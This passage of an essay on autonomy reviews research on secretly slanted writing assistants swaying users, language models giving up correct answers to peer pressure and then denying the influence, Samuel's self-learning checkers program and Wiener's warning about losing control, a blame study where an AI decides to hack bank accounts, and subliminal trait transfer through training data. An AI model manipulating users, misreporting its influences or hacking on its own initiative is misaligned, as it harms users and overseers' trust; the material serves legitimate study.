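Failing to notice what caused her opinion isn't enough to make it less Ana's own. She has forgotten where she picked up most of her beliefs about shipping, and they are still hers. But she can't correct for a slant she doesn't notice. In Castelfranchi's terms, her first filter is working, because she checks whether each suggestion is right, but she never gets to test how the suggestions were selected. Similarly, the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could reject or edit any sentence, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. One participant had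 planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because "they weren't wrong".

Ana can defend herself better against an open opponent, because she knows what it wants and can ask what it has left out or end the conversation. But she can't tell from its stated aim whether its claims are true. In Hackenburg's experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up.

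This matters for the defence that Ana had good reasons. Someone who changes her mind because of a sound argument is using her judgement, so it would be odd to call her less autonomous. But her judgement should also protect her from bad arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A person who got accurate claims may therefore have been lucky, since false ones might have moved her just as far. She isn't entirely at fault, because nobody can check 37 claims in fourteen minutes.

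The co-writing experiments raise a similar doubt. The 2023 study randomly assigned participants to a favourable or a critical assistant, and the two groups' opinions moved in opposite directions. Both assistants may have offered good reasons. But if Ana would have supported the tax after using an assistant with the opposite slant, her conclusion depended more on whoever configured the tool than on the merits of the tax. This doubt applies only to people whose answer would have changed, and the small effects suggest they are a minority.

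Perhaps Ana's opinion is her own if she keeps it after learning what happened, which is close to Christman's later test. In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, participants who learned about the bias afterwards kept their shifted opinions. They may have found the arguments convincing on reflection, which would suggest that they pass the test, but they may also have been unable to undo the change, or never believed that it had happened to them. Most users denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking, so they learned little about themselves from being told that it was biased. A better test would be to show each person the answer she gave weeks earlier and ask whether she now stands by that answer or her new one, and why. Someone who had good reasons for changing her mind could then give them, while someone who had merely drifted might go back to her earlier answer.

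### Editors, friends and newspapers

Writing assistants influence opinions in some of the same ways that people and newspapers do. An editor suggests a different ending, and the writer comes to believe it. A friend keeps returning to one side of an argument. Newspapers choose which facts to print, and few readers could say how their paper has shaped their views. If such influence destroyed autonomy, hardly anyone would be autonomous, and a person who avoided it altogether would know very little.

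This is a good argument against treating every unnoticed influence as manipulation, but it works less well for an assistant that somebody has secretly slanted. Ana can learn a newspaper's politics from its reputation and buy a rival paper, but she had no reason to suspect that her assistant was slanted. An editor usually comments on a draft that already contains the writer's thoughts. The assistant makes suggestions earlier, often before the writer has worked out what she wants to say. One of Bhat's interviewees described trying to type fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the initial idea is his.

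The failed warnings weaken part of this reply. If telling people about the bias doesn't reduce its effect, the assistant's influence doesn't depend on secrecy, and knowing a newspaper's politics may protect its readers less than they think. Secrecy still matters to autonomy, because a person who knows about the slant can at least choose a different tool or write without one.

Ana's friends disagree with one another, so their influences partly cancel out, but one model can push millions of people in the same direction. This gives whoever controls the model a kind of power that no editor has. The danger is mainly to public debate, since Ana's own autonomy is no smaller because strangers use the same assistant.

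Jakesch and colleagues note that a model can also be opinionated by accident. Ana's opinion may then be just as poorly founded, but no one has steered her towards it. She has lost some control over what she believes, but not to another agent, like Natalie in the electromagnetic storm. If the company discovers the slant and keeps it because it likes the results, her opinion then depends on the company's will, even though the suggestions on her screen haven't changed.

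## Language models that give up a correct answer when others disagree

In experiments on conformity, the experimenter records whether the subject abandons a correct answer to agree with other people or programs. These others usually all state the same answer and, unlike a slanted writing assistant, give no arguments for it.

### Asch's lines

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch told people they were taking a test of visual perception. Each participant sat with a group who were secretly working for Asch. Everyone looked at a line and said aloud which of three comparison lines had the same length. The task was easy, and the participant answered after the others. On most of the 18 rounds, the others all named the same wrong line.

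Participants repeated the wrong answer on about 32% of those rounds. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of how psychologists present such findings, reports that about 75% of participants gave in at least once. It adds that writers seldom emphasise that about 68% of the answers were independent and that some people never gave in. Even those people felt the pressure. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), they often explained why they disagreed without being asked.

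Asch also found that adding opponents beyond three made little difference. A single ally who gave the correct answer changed conformity much more, reducing it from about 32% to 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026).

*The power of social influence* replicated the result with five confederates, finding an error rate of 33%. When the researchers paid participants for correct answers, the rate fell to 25%. In another test, with political statements, participants went along with the group 38% of the time.

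### Two reasons to agree with a group

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational from normative influence. Under informational influence, a person treats other people's answers as evidence, because they may know better. Under normative influence, she goes along with them to gain acceptance or avoid conflict, whatever she believes. In Castelfranchi's terms, informational influence has to pass the filter for beliefs. Normative influence, like Tomas's threat to report Ana unless she believes his figures, gives a person a reason to say something but no reason to believe it.

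The effect of the ally suggests that much of the conformity Asch saw was normative. When six people still disagree, one more correct answer adds little evidence, but the participant is no longer alone. The effect of payment also suggests this, because money doesn't change how well people see, although it may make them look more carefully. *Manufacturing Pessimism* notes, however, that such an artificial task leaves room for informational influence. If seven people with normal sight all name the same line, a participant could reasonably wonder whether they have misunderstood the instructions.

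### When giving in is rational

Suppose Ana has to decide whether an invoice is genuine or forged, and nothing favours either answer beforehand. She is right about such invoices 70% of the time, and she thinks this one is genuine. Three colleagues who are exactly as reliable examine it separately, and all three say it is forged. Each judgement multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Ana's own judgement cancels one of theirs, so

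odds that it is forged = (7/3)³ ÷ (7/3) = (7/3)² ≈ 5.4

This is a probability of about 84%, so Ana should change her mind. But if only one colleague examined the invoice and the other two repeated his verdict, there is one independent judgement on each side, and the probability of a forgery is 50%.

Economists study a related situation, the information cascade, in which people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) cites this work as evidence that following others can be consistent with Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. But once people start following, those who come later learn less and less from their choices, because the choices no longer reflect separate judgements.

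The calculation also depends on how well Ana knows this kind of invoice. If she gets this kind right 95% of the time, her judgement gives odds of 19 to 1 that the invoice is genuine, while her three colleagues' judgements together give odds of about 12.7 to 1 that it is forged. The probability of a forgery is then only 40%, so she should keep her answer.

Before treating a changed answer as lost independence, an experimenter needs to know how reliably the agent answers the question alone and what it could reasonably assume about the others' reliability and independence. With language models, she must also rule out chance, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer differently when asked again. To detect normative influence, she can change something that has no bearing on the correct answer, such as whether a vote is secret, and see whether that changes how often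 the agent gives in.

### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted Asch's design for language models. Their test, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions about logic and language. Each model first answered alone. It then answered after reading the replies of six other "players", which the researchers had scripted, under four conditions:

- Correct Guidance: the others all give the correct answer.
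- Wrong Guidance: the others all give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the others are right in five earlier rounds, then wrong.
- Doubt: the others are wrong in five earlier rounds, then right.

For the last three conditions, the conformity rate is the share of questions the model got right alone but wrong in the group. The independence rate is the share it got right alone and under both Trust and Doubt. In a name like Qwen2-7B, the number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

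| Model | Right alone | Conformity, Wrong Guidance | Conformity, Trust | Conformity, Doubt | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.2% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 83.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.9% | 95.1% | 78.7% | 27.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 69.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 64.1% | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 74.1% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% | 56.1% |

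Every model gave up some correct answers in a group, though larger models were generally more independent. Larger majorities usually had more effect. Under Trust, GPT-4o's conformity rate rose from 17.3% with three wrong players to 37.9% with six. But having an ally sometimes increased conformity. When one of the six players gave the correct answer, Qwen2-72B's rate rose by about ten points and Llama3.1-405B's nearly doubled, to 29.7%. This differs from Asch's result, but the ally here had been wrong in all the earlier rounds, so the models may have had reason to distrust it.

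Weng and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling GPT-4o that it was a thoughtful and independent thinker raised its independence rate from 55.4% to 74.6%, and asking it to re-evaluate its answer raised the rate to 84.6%. But re-evaluation raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate under Trust from 30.5% to 45.0%, because the model often dropped its own answer for the majority's.

Compared with Ana's calculation, these figures overstate how much independence the models lost. The conformity rates include only questions that the model got right alone, but many of those answers may have been lucky guesses. One task asks whether a statement in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is true, and GPT-4o got 55% of these right alone, barely better than chance. It is sensible to give up a guess when six others disagree. The researchers also ran GPT-4o with a setting that leaves some randomness in its answers,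 so some answers would have changed on a second run anyway, and the conformity rate doesn't subtract these.

Another problem with the Trust condition is that a model that follows the others in the sixth round may be reasoning well, since their correct answers in the first five rounds are good evidence that they are reliable.

Under Doubt, the model instead goes wrong by rejecting what the group says. Llama3.1-70B seems to do this even without earlier rounds. It got 64.1% of the questions right alone, 45.4% when everyone else gave the correct answer, and 73.7% when everyone else gave the same wrong one. Its low conformity rate under Wrong Guidance therefore doesn't reflect good judgement. The group still influences a model that tends to reject its answers, and a measure of outside influence such as I(S';E|S) would count that too.

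### Tests from 2026

Soffer and colleagues followed Asch's design more closely and controlled more of these factors. They tested 12 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine tasks, including a version of Asch's test that used rows of equals signs as the lines. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly alone, then showed it each one again with seven wrong answers from other participants. The models always chose the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness.

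On average, the models gave in on 13.3% of questions, and on 6.7% if they had to explain their reasoning before answering. Both figures are well below Asch's 32%. The smallest Llama model was an exception, at 40.8%. Each model tended to give in most on the tasks that were hardest for models in general, as we would expect from informational influence. The filter doesn't separate models that are sure of their answer from those that only slightly prefer it, so giving in may sometimes have been reasonable.

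A single ally made no difference on average. The four largest models gave in slightly less, but five of the smaller ones gave in more. The small and medium-sized models mostly kept to the wrong answer until nearly a majority of the seven answers were correct. They seem to respond more to how many others give each answer than to having an ally.

Another part of the experiment is harder to explain as a response to evidence. The researchers told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and labelled the other participants blue or green. The model adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when the others were blue and 4.2% when they were green. The labels give no information about who is more accurate, so the calculation can't justify the difference. The models also followed a wrong majority of AI systems more often (17.4%) than a wrong majority of humans (11.8%). When a correct ally came from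 the opposing group, they followed their own group's wrong answer even more often. Most of these effects disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, though a small difference between blue and green remained.

All 12 were older models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six current ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a blank in a sentence a hundred times, such as "the ___ destruction of the rainforest". The researchers then had it choose from two candidate words and two fillers, first alone and then after up to ten other participants had all chosen its less preferred candidate. They asked each question a hundred times under each condition so they could distinguish a real shift from chance.

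All six models moved towards the group. When a model often used both its favourite word and the group's word on its own, it chose the group's word 22 percentage points more often with one other participant and 49 points more often with ten. With ten, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the model had never produced the group's word alone, the average shift was 30 points for words close in meaning to its favourite and zero for words with a very different meaning. As in Asch's experiment, the effect levelled off, with little change between five and ten participants.

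The basic result therefore still holds for current models, in that a unanimous group changes their choices. But several words can fill such a blank well, so no model in this experiment gave up a correct answer. The models weren't swayed by far-fetched words, which suggests that a group would find it hard to talk them out of something obvious. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group might instead mislead a model through a series of small, plausible steps, though they didn't test this.

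Other recent models do give in on questions of fact, at very different rates. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), how often models yielded to their peers ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for a Llama model. Qwen3.6-27B, which is much larger than Qwen3.5-4B, gave in 39% of the time, so larger models aren't always more resistant.

### Resisting error and accepting correction

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on independence but learn nothing from others, so *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures two abilities. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it accepts a correct answer from them after making a mistake. The six remedies in the study raise one ability while lowering the other. When models abandoned a correct answer, they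 mostly switched to the one the group had named, whereas random changes would have been spread across all the options.

The same trade-off appears in BenchForm. When Llama3.1-405B had answered a question wrongly on its own, it accepted the others' correct answer 29.0% of the time, but only 13.2% after the instruction to think independently. Weng and colleagues count this drop as an improvement because it lowers conformity, but it also means that the model corrected fewer of its wrong answers.

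*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compared how models respond to unanimous peers and to peers who disagree among themselves. Models abandoned correct answers much more often when their peers were unanimously wrong than when their peers were split. Unanimous correct peers also led to more corrections, but the increase was smaller. A good reasoner should show the opposite pattern, because she is usually surer of her answer when it is correct. Part of the difference could arise because the questions a model gets wrong on its own tend to be harder. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, didn't reliably prevent the harmful changes while keeping the useful ones.

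Castelfranchi's autonomous agent has to be open to influence, so resistance alone isn't enough for cognitive autonomy. The agent should change its answer when the others give it good evidence, and keep it otherwise. An agent that thinks for itself also helps the others, except where the aim is simply to match, as with a group convention. Soffer and colleagues point out that combining many agents' answers improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors are independent. They recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. This would prevent the case in which Ana's three colleagues share a single judgement.

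### Can a language model want to fit in?

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, looked for normative influence on a question without a correct answer. They told each of six models that it was in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display bananas or apples in a room. The prompt assigned the model a private preference and said some of the others preferred the other fruit. In one version the ballot was secret, and in another everyone could see how each person voted.

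Four of the six models abandoned their assigned preference more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote, but it gave in much more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. It also gave in more when the other participants were regular teammates it would work with again. None of these changes makes apples a better choice, so their effects match what Deutsch and Gerard called normative influence. Five of the six models also responded to informational influence, following the other participants more often when those participants had seen the room.

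The models may not have wanted approval. The prompt gave them both their preference and the role of a participant in a meeting, and a program trained to continue text may simply produce what a person in that role would probably do.

Soffer and colleagues make a similar point about their blue and green groups. People evolved in small groups where rejection was harmful, whereas a model has no group to belong to and no reputation to protect. They think the model most likely learned the pattern from its training text, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders.

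Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreeing with the user. This is another possible reason models give up correct answers, but it doesn't easily explain why they defer to other agents, whose approval isn't rewarded. A general tendency to please also wouldn't explain why a model follows an agent labelled as an outsider less than one with no label.

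Under Luck and colleagues' definition of a motivation, a model would want to fit in only if a lasting preference for acceptance led it to pursue acceptance in different ways and situations. For example, it might flatter the group, or hide a disagreement and return to it once the group had gone. The ballot experiment tests a small part of this, and such a preference would produce the sensitivity to a performance review seen in GPT-5.1. But the role in the prompt could produce the same sensitivity, so "wanting" is so far a convenient description at best. Whether a model has this motive matters less for its autonomy. If it votes differently only because others can see its vote, they influence its choice without giving it any evidence.

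Asking the models doesn't settle whether others influenced them either. Weng and colleagues questioned models about answers that had changed toward the group's answer or away from it. Llama3-70B reported that the others had influenced it in 160 of 254 cases, but GPT-4o in only 17 of 258. Like most users of the slanted writing assistants, GPT-4o usually denied an influence that comparison with its earlier answers suggested.

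People under the kind of group pressure Asch studied can say one thing and believe another, and researchers have begun to look for a similar gap in language models. *Silent Dissent* measured how strongly a model's original premise still showed in its internal activity after it gave in to its peers, compared with cases where they agreed with it. This trace was 1.35 times as strong in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.45 times as strong in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.06 times as strong in the Llama model. In the last two, just mentioning a different premise weakened the trace about as much, even when the model kept its answer, so a faint trace doesn't prove that a model has changed its mind.

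## A checkers program that learned to beat its programmer

An agent that resists its peers' influence may still be following a decision rule its designer wrote. If it can learn, it may replace part of that rule with something the designer neither wrote nor could have predicted. An early example is the checkers program that Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote in his spare time in the 1950s. Samuel claimed in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that eight to ten hours of play were enough for a computer to learn to play better than the person who programmed it.

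### How the program chose a move

The program looked ahead. It worked out every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on, usually for at least three moves. It continued for up to 20 along lines where a capture was pending. It couldn't search to the end of the game, because Samuel calculated that a complete search would take 10²¹ centuries even at three billion choices a second. So it stopped and gave each position it had reached a score:

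score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x measured the program's lead over its opponent in some respect, such as mobility or control of the centre, and the weight w was how much that respect mattered.

The program then worked backwards, assuming that its opponent would always choose the reply with the lowest score. Suppose one move leads to a score of 20 or −7, depending on the reply, and another leads to 4 or 3. The program would choose the second move, because the lowest score it can lead to is 3, compared with −7 for the first. That 3 becomes the "backed-up" score of the present position.

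Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the simpler kind, the program stored positions it had met and their backed-up scores. If a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions it played openings very well, but Samuel rated it only a "rather better-than-average novice". Rote learning left the scoring formula as Samuel had set it. In the other kind of learning, the program changed the formula.

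### How the program corrected its weights

A score backed up from several moves ahead is usually more reliable than a direct estimate. Samuel used this to let the program correct itself without a teacher. The program saved its direct estimate of a position, and at its next turn it compared this estimate with the backed-up score of the new position, a difference Samuel called delta. If delta was positive, the estimate had probably been too low, so the terms that had raised it needed more weight and the terms that had lowered it needed less.

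For each term, the program kept a correlation between −1 and 1, which recorded how consistently the sign of the term's contribution had matched the sign of delta. After each move it adjusted the correlation:

new C = old C + (s − old C) ÷ N

Here s is 1 if the signs matched this time and −1 if they didn't. N started at 16 and grew with experience, up to 256, so each move came to matter less. The term with the highest correlation got the maximum weight. If its correlation was at least n but less than n + 1 times another term's, its weight was 2ⁿ times that term's.

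Suppose the pieces are level, only two terms are in use, and the maximum weight is 8. The program is ahead by 2 in mobility and behind by 3 in control of the centre.

| | Mobility | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Program's lead | 2 | −3 |
| Old correlation | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Old weight | 8 | 4 |
| New correlation | 0.4375 | 0.1625 |
| New weight | 8 | 2 |

The direct estimate is 8 × 2 − 4 × 3 = 4. One turn later, the search gives 20, so delta is 16. Mobility contributed positively, so its correlation rises by (1 − 0.40)/16. The centre contributed negatively, so its correlation changes by (−1 − 0.24)/16. The ratio of the two correlations grows from about 1.7 to about 2.7, and mobility's weight is now four times the centre's instead of twice. With the new weights, the direct estimate would have been 8 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 10, which is closer to 20.

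If a correlation fell below zero, the program reversed the sign of that term, so a feature that had counted as a strength now counted as a weakness. The program could also change which terms it used. Samuel had supplied 38, and the program used 16 at a time. After each move, it gave a mark to the term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the back of the queue of reserves and replaced it with the term at the front.

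The program couldn't alter the piece-advantage term. Without a fixed term, it could have made its estimates agree perfectly with its searches by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board (Samuel's example). It would then have had no errors to correct and would have learned nothing about checkers.

To train the program, Samuel had it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha failed three times, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero to get Alpha out of what was probably a dead end.

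In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. At least 20 different terms held the top position, and two of them returned to it with their signs reversed. Fairly good amateurs who played against the program partway through agreed that it was "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". Samuel then revised the learning procedure, partly because new terms were gaining too much weight on too little evidence. In the first 28 games of the next series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6.

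Alpha's record against Beta shows that the program improved, but not that it was better than Samuel. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the program began beating Samuel "quite early on". Beating him was not a demanding standard, though. In his 1967 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel acknowledged that the program still couldn't outplay checkers masters.

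### What Samuel fixed and what he could no longer predict

The program's play involved three levels, and Samuel's control was different at each.

| Level | Example | What determined it | Could Samuel predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Moving a piece towards the centre | The position, the search and the current weights | Not without repeating the search |
| Weights | Counting mobility four times as much as the centre | The learning procedure and the games played | Not without recalculating every correction |
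| Learning procedure | Adjusting correlations by the formula above | Samuel | Yes, because he wrote it |

The program's moves would have been hard to predict even with fixed weights, because it searched more positions than Samuel could have checked in his head. But with fixed weights, it would have been applying his judgement of what matters in checkers. After learning, it applied a judgement he hadn't made, since he started the first series with equal weights and the differences that emerged came from the games.

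Samuel had also fixed the goal. If he had reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would have tried to lose its pieces and, as he noted, could only have learnt to play "a better and better give-away game". The program was therefore autonomous from him in its choice of weights but not in its goal of winning. The US military document that Omicini quotes allows for this combination, in which autonomous systems can use machine learning to "develop modified strategies for themselves" while humans still set the goal.

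The program also had little protection against other players. In the first series, its opponents' bad play often misled it, because it took a blunder as evidence that it had underrated its own position. Anyone who knew the procedure could have distorted its weights by playing badly on purpose. Castelfranchi's agent would check whether a source deserved to be believed, but this program learned from every opponent in the same way. Samuel reduced the problem by having the program correct fewer terms when delta was positive. With this change, the program in the example above would have updated only the correlation for the centre, though the weights would have come out the same.

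### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) used checkers programs as evidence that machines can escape "from the completely effective control" of their makers. He rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He wrote that players who had faced these programs found them original, both in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy.

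Control, for Wiener, depends on information. He compared the operator of a fast learning machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he doesn't feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a switch that stops the machine but not know when to use it. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before he realised that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener's argument has three steps:

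1. To prevent a harmful result, a maker must recognise it while there is still time to intervene.
2. A learning machine can act on a policy its maker didn't write, faster than the maker can work out what that policy is.
3. Therefore, a maker can lose effective control of a machine that he is still able to switch off.

One could test Wiener's claim by giving the maker the program and a record of everything it has learned from, then asking him to identify its next serious mistake in the time the machine takes to make it. If he regularly succeeds, Wiener is wrong about that machine. Samuel found out why the first series had been erratic only by analysing it afterwards, which supports the second step. But the mistakes only lost games of checkers, and Samuel could restore an earlier version of the formula by hand.

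Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of his answer. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in. He argued:

1. A machine does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
2. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.
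3. Therefore, it has no will of its own.

This too can be tested, by changing the instruction that an apparent intention supposedly comes from. If the sign of the piece advantage is reversed, a program that plays to win will play to lose, as Samuel's view implies. If a goal persisted after all its supposed sources had changed, that would be evidence against him. But if "derived" covers everything that results from following the rules, no behaviour could count against his claim.

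Samuel's own experiments show why the word needs a narrower meaning. During part of the second series, a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's formula. The machine followed its program exactly, so it hadn't malfunctioned, but it didn't do what Samuel intended. Wiener worried about this kind of gap. In "The Monkey's Paw", a story he retells, a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The father made the wish, but he never wanted it granted that way.

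Samuel and Wiener could therefore both be right about the checkers program. Its goals can all come from Samuel, as he claimed, even if he can't foresee what it will do to reach them, as Wiener claimed. They disagree about whether the origin of its goals should reassure anyone. It shouldn't, because a maker who supplied every rule may still notice a bad result too late. But a machine can go out of control in this way without forming a purpose opposed to its maker's.

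Samuel also claimed that anyone who disagrees with him must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. A compatibilist can reject both options, because she thinks people can have a will even if their actions are fully determined. Samuel's standard would also make it hard to say that Ernie has a will, since the goddess in the zygote argument planned his life before he was born.

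Neither man persuaded the other. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier, more optimistic article by Wiener. He called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears "largely unjustified", and argued that computers had contributed greatly to human progress. That is evidence about the effects of computers up to then, but not about whether their makers could follow what the machines were doing.

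### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

The view that Samuel defended goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She held that the engine couldn't originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing named this "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), nine years before Samuel's paper.

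Turing considered two versions of the objection. The first was that machines never do anything new, and he asked how anyone can be sure that a person's original work didn't grow out of what teachers had taught them. The second was that machines never surprise us, and he replied that they often surprised him. He thought people who deny this assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Samuel knew every rule in his program but couldn't foresee which weights it would learn.

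Surprise alone is weak evidence of independence, since a long multiplication can surprise the person who does it. Turing expected more than surprise from a learning machine. He thought its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it, even if the teacher could partly predict its behaviour. Turing also asked how a machine could change its rules if fixed rules always determine what it does. He answered that learning changes only less fundamental rules, and he compared the fixed ones to the Constitution of the United States. In Samuel's program, the weights could change from move to move, while the learning procedure stayed fixed.

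On one reading, the program refutes Lovelace. Samuel knew how to order it to learn, but he couldn't have ordered it to use the weights it ended up with, because he didn't know them. Her objection is stronger when applied to the terms. The program chose among terms that Samuel had given it, and he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own. He had tried and failed to define some ideas that expert players used, so he couldn't put them on the list and the program couldn't discover them. The program was likewise limited to the weighted sum that Samuel had given it, until he replaced the sum in 1967 with tables that he thought much better.

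### Autonomy as reliance on one's own experience

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts. They describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution built in the assumption that the beetle still has the ball, and the beetle can't learn that this is false.

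By this definition, Samuel's program became more autonomous as it replaced equal weights with weights learned from its own games. It was still not fully autonomous, because it relied on Samuel for its terms and the value of pieces. This fits the distinction between levels well. Learning matters in practice because an agent that can learn may overcome its designer's mistakes.

But the definition doesn't take into account who chose the experience. Suppose someone builds a checkers program with almost no prior knowledge and trains it only on games in which a certain opening wins. The program adopts the opening. It counts as highly autonomous because it relied almost entirely on experience, although the person who selected the games decided how it would play. Selecting only games in which the opening loses could have taught the same program to avoid it.

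Russell and Norvig could reply that such a selection of games contains the designer's prior knowledge, so relying on it makes the program less autonomous. That would be the right result when the trainer built the program and selected the games with an outcome in mind. But the definition would then need a way to separate what the data reflect about the world from what they reflect about the person who chose them. It would also need to cover people other than the designer, and unintended influence, such as when language models acquire traits their developers didn't choose.

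When a program plays against itself, its experience is more its own, because its moves help produce that experience. Samuel still controlled part of what his program experienced. In the first 14 games of the first series, he forced Beta to begin with each of the seven possible opening moves in turn. The added variety probably helped the program, so a designer's choice of data can also make an agent better able to judge for itself. The selected games make an agent less able to do so, because they leave out the evidence against the opening.

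### Who people think caused the harm

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people divide responsibility among a user, an AI system and its developer. In each of five studies, participants from the United Kingdom and the United States read a story in which hundreds of bank accounts were hacked. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party had caused the harm and how much blame it deserved.

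One study, with about 160 participants, varied the AI's autonomy. At the low level, the user told the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank. At the medium level, he asked only for money, and the AI decided to hack accounts. At the high level, he mentioned his political ambitions, and the AI decided to seek money and influence.

| AI's autonomy | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
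|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Medium | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| High | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The ratings changed sharply when the AI chose the means, but hardly at all when it also chose the goal. Castelfranchi considers choosing a goal the more important step. Participants may have cared mainly about who decided to commit the crime, and the AI made that decision at both the medium and high levels.

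When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human hacked the accounts, participants always rated the human as more of a cause than the AI. When the AI had specified the crime, they rated the human who obeyed above 80 and the AI below 60. Participants therefore judged obedience differently in a human than in an AI, and Carro and Lagnado suggest that they saw the human as freer to refuse.

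Another study added the developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer discovered before release that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors, and the user then ordered the hacking. Participants judged that the developer and the user had contributed to the hacking to a similar degree, but blamed the user more. In the other version, the developer skipped the safety tests and the AI chose to hack the accounts. Participants again judged the causal contributions of the developer and the AI to be similar, but blamed the AI more.

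Adding the developer lowered ratings of the user, especially when the AI chose the crime, but had little effect on ratings of the AI. Some scholars worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous system does. These participants, though, held a human responsible even when they saw the AI as a major cause. Their ratings can't establish who really had control, and people may overestimate how much control developers have.

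The developer also behaved badly in both versions, so the results don't separate responsibility for making an AI from responsibility for releasing it carelessly. A further study could separate the two by describing a developer who tested the system thoroughly and had no reason to expect what it later learned to do.

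## Language models that pick up traits their training data never mention

Training a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves elsewhere, so developers can easily fail to foresee what it will learn. Two experiments first reported in 2025 show this using fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine which word it is likely to produce next.

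### Owls and numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues gave the name "subliminal learning" to an effect in which one model, the teacher, passes a trait to another, the student, through data that have nothing to do with the trait. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers instruct a model to love owls.
2. They ask this teacher to continue sequences of numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
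4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, which never receives the instruction about owls, on the remaining answers.
5. They ask this student what its favourite animal is.

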